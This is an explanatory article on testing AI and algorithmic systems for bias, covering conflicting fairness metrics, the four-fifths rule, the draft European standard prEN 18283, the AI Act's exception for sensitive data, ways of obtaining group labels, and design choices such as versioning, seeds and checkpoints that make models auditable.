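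Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a paper on tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their three conditions were that a score of 70% means a 70% chance in every group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and that the same is true of people who turn out negative. A model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. They also showed that meeting the conditions even approximately requires base rates that are nearly equal or predictions that are nearly perfect.

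Both papers help explain the argument over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to unequal false-positive rates. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant roughly the same probability of reoffending for Black and White defendants, which is a claim about precision. Recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, so both sides could be right about the numbers. They disagreed about which number a court should care about, and the formula can't determine that.

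The conflict disappears if base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because its precision is then 100% in both groups, even if it misses some qualified people. (A tool that selects only unqualified people also satisfies the equation, with a precision of zero.) Real systems rarely come close to any of these cases, although base rates can be similar enough for the remaining gap to fall within the tolerance.

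Equal selection rates are harder still to combine with equal error rates. The selection rate is S = F + p(T − F), so when both groups have the same T and F, the gap between them is:

S(A) − S(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] × (T − F)

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the 21 points in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if T equals F, which means the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. Perfect predictions would widen the gap. A tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which lowers the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.40.

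A developer can still choose to give up one measure for another. To select 45% of group B as well, the tool would have to pick 210 more people from it, at least 170 of them unqualified, because only 40 qualified people are left. The false-positive rate for group B would rise from 10% to at least 31%, and precision would fall from 67% to 44% at best. If the developer chose to equalise precision instead, and the tool still had to find 80% of the qualified people, it could select only 20 unqualified applicants from group B, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be selected as one from group B.

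Some of these corrections may be unlawful. A common way to equalise rates is to set a different cutoff score for each group, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this by race, sex, religion or national origin. Before choosing a measure, a developer should therefore check which corrections the law would allow if the tool failed.

### Comparing people instead of groups

All the measures above are averages over groups, and an average can hide unfairness to individuals. **Individual fairness**, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone first defines a distance that measures how much any two applicants differ with respect to the job. The difference between their chances of selection must not exceed that distance, so two applicants at distance zero must have the same chance. Defining the distance is difficult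 because it involves making most of the judgments about fairness, such as whether a year of volunteering counts as much as a year of paid experience.

Under **counterfactual fairness**, proposed by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues in 2017, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Changing "Emily" to "Jack" on a CV only approximates this. If Emily had been a man, she might also have taken different school subjects or had no career break, so a full test requires a causal model of how sex affects the rest of the CV. Experts often disagree about such models, and the data usually can't show which model is right.

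A more practical compromise is to compare people who match on the features that matter for the job. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a ranking that correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education. A demographic parity test would flag this ranking. A ranking can also look fair on average but consistently place members of one group below others with identical qualifications. The thesis proposes a statistical method, CONDOR, that removes the influence of the chosen features from both the ranking and the group label, then measures the remaining association between them. It works without access to the scoring formula, but the auditor must still decide which features are legitimate. If the auditor counts unbroken employment as legitimate, the result will leave out much of the disadvantage to mothers.

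The same work describes a fault that comparing selection rates cannot reveal. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, the thesis trains a second model to predict a person's group solely from estimates of how much each feature contributed to each decision. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. This is evidence about the process, but it does not show which group is disadvantaged or by how much, so the test complements an outcome measure but cannot replace one.

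### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark in this field dates from 1978, when four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", so the impact ratio should be at least 0.80. The hiring tool's ratio is 0.53. To reach 0.80 without changing its decisions about group A, it would have to select 360 people from group B, of whom no more than 200 could be qualified.

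The rule was always a screening device. Under the guidelines, smaller differences could count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger ones might not count if they came from too few people to be reliable. Showing adverse impact does not settle a lawsuit, because an employer can defend the test as job-related and "consistent with business necessity". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal impact. Rejected applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not amend.

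Developers have borrowed the number for lending, health care and much else, often without these qualifications. It has several weaknesses as a general pass mark:

- **It depends on how common selection is.** Rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.50 and a clear failure, although the gap is one percentage point. Rates of 95% and 80% give 0.84 and a pass, although the tool rejects one group four times as often as the other.
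- **It ignores qualifications.** Imagine a tool that selects 300 qualified people from group A and 300 people at random from group B. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a qualified applicant has a 60% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B.
- **It does not add up across stages.** A CV screen and a video interview that each score 0.85 both pass. Together they give 0.72, which fails, and if two companies supply them, neither will see that figure in its own tests.

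Measured disparities also depend partly on chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* objects to comparing one calculated number with a fixed cutoff, because this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. An impact ratio is still worth reporting because it is simple and needs no labels, but a passing ratio is a poor reason to stop testing for bias.

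EU law has no equivalent number. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, has a section on whether technical standards will determine when a system is "too biased or discriminatory".

### The draft European standard

The standard prEN 18283 could come closest to deciding this. It comes from a working group in the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the project, says the standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from "algorithmic factors, such as algorithm design choices". This scope is wider than that of Article 10 of the AI Act, which deals only with data.

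The draft leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft acknowledges a provider cannot optimise every bias metric at once, and prescribes a procedure for choosing among them. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It then chooses a metric for each risk, justifies the choice, and fixes its tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

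For the hiring tool, a thorough provider might write something like this (the tolerances are invented, and the results ignore sampling error):

| Risk to group B | Metric | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool overlooks qualified applicants | Gap in true-positive rates | At most 5 points | 0 points: pass |
| The tool reproduces past exclusion from the job | Impact ratio | At least 0.80 | 0.53: fail |
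| Recruiters learn to distrust the tool's recommendations | Gap in precision | At most 10 points | 22 points: fail |

A less thorough provider could list only the overlooked applicants and pass. An auditor could still ask why the profile leaves out past exclusion, so even an incomplete profile is a better starting point than a single statement that the tool is fair. While writing the profile, the provider may also discover that its own goals are incompatible. This provider has asked for nearly equal true-positive rates, an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and nearly equal precision, but a useful model is unlikely to achieve all three when the base rates are 50% and 20%. The provider has to decide which risk matters most, and explain why, before it sees the results.

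According to Napolitano, the draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presume so until someone proves otherwise. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and a small test finds a gap of three points with a margin of error of four either way. The true gap could be zero, so a conventional significance test would report no significant difference, and many developers would call that a pass. But the true gap could also be seven, so a provider that has to show the gap is below five would need a larger test. Testing on few people therefore makes it harder to pass, whereas under the conventional approach it makes it easier.

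Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output, but Napolitano reports that the draft only recommends it for real-world outcomes. For a hiring tool, the output is the shortlist and the outcome is who gets the job. Making outcome testing optional is understandable because the standard applies before release, when there are no outcomes to measure. But a provider can then comply without finding out whether recruiters ignore the women on the shortlist.

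None of this is binding yet. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, said in February that the working group aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June. The public comment period opened in October and was due to close on 24 November 2026, according to *Draft standards open for comments*, a list from the Dutch standards body NEN. The committee now has to deal with the comments. A provider that follows the standard will have a presumption of conformity only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

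The related standard on quality management suggests how long this could take. Its comment period closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reports that it drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes from national members, but the Official Journal still cited it on 14 October, about eight and a half months after comments closed. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready in August 2027, less than four months before the duties for hiring and credit tools begin. It could well be later, because bias is probably harder to agree on.

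### Who should decide what is fair

Napolitano's main objection is that companies will still decide what counts as fair. The provider picks the metric, sets the tolerance and, for most systems in Annex III, assesses its own compliance. It shares the bias profile only with the authorities. Rejected applicants have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose, what biases it found or how much disparity it considered acceptable.

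The dispute over Facebook's job advertisements shows how far a company's idea of fairness can differ from a regulator's. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had targeted neither sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that its algorithms are simply meant to reach the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found discrimination in February 2025, and France's equality regulator did the same in October. If Meta had written its own bias profile, it might have chosen to measure how well the system predicted interest among women and among men. A system could do well on that measure and still leave most women unaware of a mechanic's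 job.

The scope of prEN 18283 makes this worry more concrete. DIN says the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the provider must also start from the categories in the Charter. But a company could read the scope narrowly and argue that the standard doesn't cover a disparity its specification accepts. The final text should rule out that reading.

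*Standardised bias?* points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. But deciding what counts as fair is partly a moral question, and legislators have given these bodies little help with it. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper that finds the meaning of "fairness" as a legal term remains unclear and examines its use in four EU laws, including the AI Act. The committee's work is also hard for outsiders to follow because ongoing projects are confidential. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to ensure greater openness. During the comment period, however, anyone with a free NEN account could read the draft.

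No single metric suits every use. A law that required equal selection rates everywhere would force a test for sickle cell disease to flag people of African and northern European descent equally often, although the disease is far more common in people of African descent. A law that required equal true-positive rates would not protect innocent people whom a fraud detector wrongly accuses. Because the measures conflict, a law that required all of them would forbid most useful systems, including some that are fairer than the human decisions they replace.

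Even if no single metric suits every system, it doesn't follow that each company should choose its own. A regulator could set a default metric for each use, such as the gap in false-positive rates for fraud detection, and let providers depart from it if they give reasons. It could also require providers to publish their bias profiles, so that applicants' groups and researchers could challenge a weak justification before the tool had rejected thousands of people.

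Even without such rules, a provider's choice of metric need not limit what an auditor can find. Every group measure in the hiring example comes from the same four counts for each group: qualified people selected and rejected, and unqualified people selected and rejected. An auditor can calculate the measures the developer did not choose if the developer records those counts and how it decided who was qualified, but not if it records only the gap in true-positive rates, which is zero in this case.

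## Obtaining the group data that bias tests need

An auditor comparing a tool's results for two groups needs to know which group each person belongs to, but developers often don't have that information. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, lists the usual reasons: the institution never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent.

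Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not prevent ethnic bias, because other inputs can stand in for it. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) shows this with a simplified version of a real Dutch case. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so the grants office uses a system to find students who may have registered a false address. The system uses only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The office could check whether these inputs together act as a proxy for ethnicity by trying to predict students' ethnicity from them, but it would first need to know some students' ethnicity. The auditors of the real system lacked this information, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not protect.

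Privacy law is a large part of the difficulty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data. EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds, and four of them are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not, so a provider can usually test a hiring tool for bias against women without needing an exception to the prohibition. For the other four, it could ask applicants for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that made an exception for bias testing.

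### What Article 4a allows

Article 4a of the AI Act now provides an exception, replacing a narrower rule in Article 10(5). It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Parliament and Council wanted it to apply early so that providers could begin testing before they are required to examine data for bias.

Paragraph 1 allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum interprets the phrase through the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim. A provider that could run the same test on 5,000 people's records would therefore struggle to justify collecting 500,000. It must also meet all six of these conditions:

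- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
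- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its GDPR records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Paragraph 2 extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, under the same conditions. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum mentions a Dutch dating app, Breeze, whose developer had to correct its algorithm for bias but could not use the old exception because dating apps are not high-risk. The new exception would cover Breeze. However, paragraph 2 creates no obligation to look for bias.

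The scope of paragraph 1 is less clear. Van Bekkum read the old rule as covering bias in the datasets used for development, but not bias in the model itself or bias that appears when a customer uses the system in a new setting. Paragraph 1 keeps the old reference to Article 10, which deals with datasets, but paragraph 2 does not refer to it. Read literally, this would let a dating app's developer use ethnicity data to test the finished app, while the provider of a hiring tool could use such data only to examine its datasets. Lawmakers probably did not intend this difference. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, are preparing joint guidelines that will discuss bias detection. The guidelines could clarify the scope of paragraph 1.

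### How an outside auditor can work

The ban on access by other parties makes external audits harder. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required only "appropriate" safeguards. In published slides, the French privacy authority traces the ban to the Parliament's version of May 2023 (CNIL, 2023). Article 4a does not define "other parties". A firm hired by the provider might argue that it acts on the provider's behalf and so is not another party, but a journalist or university researcher could not. Notified bodies are also in an awkward position, because Annex VII entitles them to full access to the relevant datasets but Article 4a does not mention them.

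The safest arrangement is to leave the data with the provider. The auditor writes the test, the provider runs it on the labelled records while the auditor watches, and the auditor takes away only the counts. For a hiring tool and two groups, there are four counts, the number of people selected and the number rejected in each group, or eight if the auditor also separates qualified from unqualified applicants. This arrangement fits a recital of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The recital favours technology that brings algorithms to the data without copying or transmitting the data. The auditor still has to trust that the provider used the right records. Small counts can also reveal individual results. If only one deaf person applied, a table showing that the tool selected no deaf applicants reveals that person's result.

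An auditor can also recruit volunteers who state their ethnicity, consent to its use and submit applications to the tool. The ban should not affect these data, because they never came from the provider. Article 4a names only providers and deployers, so it would not help a company that wanted to collect group data once and supply many developers. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes a similar gap in the original proposal, which did not allow data brokers to collect sensitive data on others' behalf.

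The deletion rule also means that nobody can repeat the test once the provider has corrected the bias and deleted the data. The provider should therefore at least keep the counts for each group.

### The dispute over the exception

Civil-society groups opposed the wider exception. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital-rights network EDRi and groups including Amnesty International, argues that the exception risks making sensitive data a normal part of AI development. EDRi also considers pseudonymisation weak protection, since recent research shows that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It further objects that misuse is harder for regulators to notice in systems outside the high-risk category, because those systems escape most of the Act's requirements.

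Lawmakers replied in the recitals that detecting bias is a substantial public interest and that harmful bias also occurs outside the high-risk list. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and could shut some groups out of public services. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, supported the extension in principle in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They reasoned that failing to find bias may put more people at risk than testing for it does.

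The EDPB and EDPS wanted tighter limits on the exception. The Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", and they asked for the stricter test to be restored. Lawmakers restored it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the exception to apply outside high-risk systems only where the bias poses a sufficiently serious risk. The final text limits the kind of harm but sets no minimum severity.

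EDRi's most persuasive objection is about oversight. Data protection authorities can inspect a provider's reasons for using sensitive data, but only if they know the provider holds it, and Article 4a does not require the provider to tell them. A duty to notify the authority would help and would not prevent any useful test.

### Asking, linking and guessing

A developer with a legal basis still has to find out who belongs to which group. **Asking people** is the most direct method, and for religion or sexual orientation it is often the only good one. But if people are asked after a decision, the result may affect who replies. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B. The employer then surveys all the applicants. In group A, everyone is equally likely to reply. In group B, half of the selected applicants reply but only a quarter of the rejected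 ones. The survey would show selection rates of 30% for group A and 33% for group B, which reverses the true order. An employer should therefore ask everyone before the decision and keep the answers away from recruiters.

Tomar studied how missing group labels affect an audit that compares several methods of reducing bias and recommends one. Using four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, Tomar hid some or all of the labels from the methods, and the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. However, it changed in 53.8% of cases when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample. Reporting only the first figure would make missing labels look far more disruptive than they were. Tomar kept the complete labels for measuring the results, so the experiment does not show that an auditor can measure a gap between groups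 without them.

**Linking to official records** avoids the problem of people who don't reply. In the Dutch student-grant case, Statistics Netherlands later supplied aggregate figures on students' migration background, so the auditors could test for bias without seeing any student's record. But an office can link only what the state records, and a population register may show where someone was born but not their religion or disability. Published postcode averages are a poor substitute because, as Van Bekkum notes, they describe the general population, which probably differs from the students who receive grants.

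**Inferring the group from name and address** is common in US lending, where lenders often may not ask about race. The usual method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | name, area) ∝ P(group | name) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with a person's surname belong to group A and half to group B. If 3 in 10,000 of all group A members live in the person's area, and 1 in 10,000 of all group B members do, the probability that the person belongs to group A is 0.5 × 3 ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%. The method works badly where groups share surnames and neighbourhoods, and it can't identify most disabilities. The GDPR's rules on special category data still apply, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that they also cover data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

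*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that such guesses often introduce bias and legal problems. It proposes combining separate datasets, such as a company's decisions and public statistics on groups, and finding every combination of group and decision that fits both. The result may be a range rather than a single number. If a postcode has 50 applicants from each of two groups and the tool selects 25 of the 100, either group's selection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The range is narrower when, in most areas, almost all applicants belong to one group.

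### How wrong labels hide bias

Inferred labels are sometimes wrong, and random mistakes make a disparity look smaller. Take two groups of equal size with selection rates a and b, and suppose a share e of the people in each group get the wrong label, whether or not the tool selected them. Because the groups are the same size, the people labelled A are a mixture of 1 − e real members of A and e members of B. The measured rates are therefore:

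measured rate for A = (1 − e)a + eb

measured rate for B = (1 − e)b + ea

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (1 − 2e)(a − b)

If 20% of group labels are wrong, the auditor sees only 60% of the true gap in selection rates. For example, if the tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the measured rates are 28% and 22%, so a 10-point gap appears as 6 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With 25% of labels wrong, the ratio would be 0.82 and the tool would pass.

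Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose there are 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with true selection rates of 30% and 20%, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The method labels 260 people as B, but 180 of them belong to A. The measured selection rates are 29.7% for A and 26.9% for B, so the 10-point gap shrinks to less than three points.

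An auditor who knows the error rate of the group labels can correct the measured gap. For two groups of equal size with 20% of labels wrong, dividing the measured gap of 6 points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 10. The division also makes the margin of error two-thirds wider, so the auditor needs a larger sample to get the same precision.

The correction fails if labelling mistakes depend on the tool's decision. In the earlier example, the tool selected 300 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose the method labels everyone in A correctly but mistakes 200 members of B for A, perhaps because they live in mostly group A neighbourhoods. If the tool rejected all 200, the measured rates are 300 out of 1,200 and 200 out of 800, which are both 25%, so the gap disappears. If the tool selected 100 of the 200, the measured rates are 33.3% and 12.5%, and the gap looks about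 twice as large as it is. The overall share of wrong labels is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs a sample of people who have stated their own group, and has to check the error rate separately among those selected and those rejected.

### Encrypted answers and synthetic records

Encrypted computation can produce accurate counts without showing anyone an individual's answer. In a simple version, each applicant's device turns the answer (1 for group B, 0 for group A) into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The developer receives one number and an independent body, such as an equality regulator, receives the other. Neither can work out the answer from its number alone. The developer then tells the body which application codes the tool selected, and each adds up its numbers for those codes. By combining the two totals, they learn only how many of the selected people are in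 group B.

This protects applicants' answers, but applicants still have to give them, and the two organisations must not secretly pool their numbers. The guidelines also need to clarify whether one half of a split answer counts as sensitive data under Article 4a.

A developer can create synthetic data by fitting a statistical model to real records and using it to generate records of artificial people with similar patterns. Building the model still requires group labels collected from real people. Under Article 4a, a provider may not use real sensitive data if synthetic data would be effective.

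### How much data an auditor can do without

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested synthetic data and several other ways of limiting what an auditor receives. They simulated audits of two models. One predicted whether 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted whether 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of its records, audited it for racial bias on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits.

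Researchers have compared three levels of access for auditors. At the first level, the auditor gets only the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only these counts when it investigated the tax authority's childcare benefit algorithm, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination. At the second level, the auditor gets individual records and either receives the model's predictions or can run the model to obtain them. ProPublica's study of COMPAS used such records. At the third level, the auditor has individual records but no predictions, and has to train a copy of the model based on its known type and settings.

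Both models showed fairly little racial disparity, so the researchers also created versions with a large one by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. They then degraded the data and checked how often the auditor's estimate stayed within the 95% confidence interval of a full audit. For the large disparities, the results were:

| What the auditor received | Reoffending model | Health insurance model |
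|---|---|---|
| Counts with moderate random noise, full sample | 100% | 100% |
| Individual records, 30% of the sample | 65% | 64% |
| Records without the least important input | 12% | 51% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing in the disadvantaged group | 86% | 49% |
| Records with 5% of those values missing | Under 1% | 5% |
| Synthetic records | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The noise in the first row comes from differential privacy, a technique that changes published counts at random so that they reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. The parameter ε sets the amount of noise. In this experiment, the average change to a count was 1/ε people, so the ε of 0.5 in the table changed each count by about two people on average. A change of two hardly matters in a count of thousands. With only 1,000 people in the data, 8% of estimates for the health insurance model stayed within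 the interval, but Zaccour and colleagues judged that even these estimates were very unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. An estimate outside the interval is less precise but may still correctly show which group is at a disadvantage.

Small samples can lead to the more serious mistake of getting the direction of bias wrong. When the reoffending model labelled Black people as likely to reoffend seven percentage points more often than White people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a higher rate for White people, as did a quarter of samples of 500. A developer that hands over only a few hundred records in the name of data minimisation, the GDPR principle of using no more data than necessary, may therefore mislead the auditor. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the same principle requires data to be adequate for their purpose.

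Removing inputs from the records is harmless if they already contain the model's predictions. If the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records, the removal causes errors, and it made large disparities look smaller. When values were missing from the disadvantaged group's records, a fair model looked biased and a very biased one looked slightly less biased than it was. A provider should therefore supply the original predictions with the records, which takes little effort.

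Training a copy of the model worked about as well as having the real predictions, provided the auditor had the same number of records left for the test. But training the copy also takes records. For the reoffending model, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get estimates within the interval at least 90% of the time. The simulation also assumed that the auditor knew the model's exact type and settings, which a developer that withholds its predictions may not reveal.

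Synthetic data did worst. The researchers tried four generators, and all four made every real disparity look smaller. In data from one of them, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally even when the disparity was large. A provider that tested only on synthetic records could easily conclude that a biased system was fair. These results also give providers a good reason to record, under Article 4a, that synthetic data would not have been effective.

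Noisy counts are therefore the best of these options for an auditor who isn't allowed to see sensitive data, though the auditor can't use them to work out why a disparity exists. The simulations used complete, correct group labels and compared only two racial groups at a time. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred people in each group even when the data are perfect. Few datasets contain that many disabled women from one ethnic minority. Adding noise to such small counts can hide a disparity, but people in small groups are the easiest to identify if no noise is added.

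## Design choices that make a model testable

Group labels are of little use if nobody can find the version of the model that made the decisions, or if a test gives a different result each time. Whether an auditor can run a meaningful test depends on engineering choices that developers make early, usually for other reasons. Some are hard to reverse. For example, a team that did not save a half-trained model can recover it only by training it again, and the copy may differ.

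### Fixed versions and a faithful test interface

An audit finding applies to one version of a system, so every version needs a number. That number must change whenever anything that can affect a decision changes: the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the prompt if there is a language model, the filters or the cutoff score. If an employer lowers the cutoff from 70 to 65 but the product is still "version 3", two audits of version 3 can disagree and both be correct. Auditors also need to be able to run old versions, for example to test a complaint about a rejection from last spring. The files for a typical hiring model are small, and most of the cost is in maintaining old software that can still run them. Unannounced changes also cause problems for outside researchers. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Facebook's algorithm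 changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation.

The auditor also needs a test interface for submitting thousands of cases and collecting the decisions. It should run the same code, at the same settings, as the live product, because companies often compress a model for live use by storing its numbers less precisely, and the compressed model can decide differently. This takes more work than offering a separate research copy, since the developer has to keep invented applicants off real shortlists.

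In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested a 24-billion-parameter language model that predicted from census records whether people had a job. They set a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap between men's and women's selection rates. At full precision, the model selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. With 8-bit numbers, a common setting for live use, it selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. When Zhang and Chu made the 8-bit model select as many people as the original, it also failed, so its earlier pass did not show that it was fairer.

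Different settings rarely changed a verdict, and did so only when the original result's margin of error included the pass mark. Smaller differences in arithmetic between graphics chips changed no verdicts in the main tests. A developer whose result is well inside the tolerance can probably rely on a research copy, but one whose result passes narrowly should repeat the test on the live configuration.

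### Repeatable outputs

Unlike a scorecard, a language model may give the same applicant different scores, even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times at this setting. The answers varied because the server processed requests in batches whose size depended on how busy it was. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the choice of word.

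A developer can force a fixed order, but the system then runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a partly optimised version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. Even so, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56%, because it slowed every other request in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant instead, which raised output by 15% to 324% over earlier methods, but it guarantees repeatable answers only while the hardware and software stay the same.

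Most bias audits don't need exact repeatability. A selection rate over thousands of applicants barely moves when a few answers change, and forcing a fixed order only for the audit would test a slightly different configuration from the live one. It is easier to run each case several times and report the variation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), two passes of the same OpenAI model over the same items differed on 18.2% of the items in the top 30%, while switching from the previous version changed 27.3%. An auditor with one pass from each version would have attributed the entire 27.3% change to the new version, although about two-thirds of it was ordinary noise.

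Training also involves chance, so developers should record the random seed, the number from which the training program derives random choices such as the order of the records. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues, 2023) found that fairness measures vary widely between training runs, mainly because of the order of the records. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their seed. The overall bias score varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. A developer could therefore train ten models and release the one that happens to pass a bias test. That pass may mean little, because the seeds that did best on one bias test in the study were not the best on another. An auditor should ask for the results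 of every seed the developer tried.

The developer has to save the model itself, because recording the seed does not guarantee that anyone can recreate it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute the difference to splitting the work across many chips.

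### Separate components and saved checkpoints

Few products consist of one model. Suppose a hiring product has a parser, which turns each CV into a table of jobs and dates, and a model that scores the table. The parser misreads CVs with career breaks, so it loses the work history of 200 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men. The model selects 30% of the applicants whose history it receives and none of the others, so the product selects 24% of the women and 28.5% of the men.

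When a parser turns CVs into tables for a model, the parser's mistakes can cause a gap in results between groups. An auditor who can test only the whole product will find the gap but may well blame the model, and retraining the model on better data would leave the parser's mistakes in place. The fault is easy to find if the auditor can feed CVs to the parser alone and correct tables to the model alone. For this, the developer has to provide a working entry point at each stage and store intermediate results securely, since they contain personal data. The auditor still has to test the whole product, because two stages that pass separately can fail when combined.

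Checkpoints show where in training a disparity appeared, just as separate components show where in the finished product it appeared. The weights are enough for inspection, but to resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, Nadkarni and colleagues also needed the training data in their original order and the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. With Adam, a common optimiser, a full checkpoint holds about three numbers per weight. At four bytes per number, a full checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 84 gigabytes, and 150 of them take about 13 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training such a model. *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of open language models, includes 386 full checkpoints from which anyone can resume training.

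### Keeping protected attributes apart from the inputs

A developer can keep applicants' sex or ethnicity in a separate table, linked to their applications by a code, and block the training program from reading it. Zhang and Chu did something similar with mortgage applications. None of their models' 538 inputs was race, ethnicity or sex, but the researchers kept those attributes and could still compare the groups' results. This approach requires a second, well-protected store of data. A developer who deletes the attributes doesn't need that store, but can no longer calculate a selection rate for any group.

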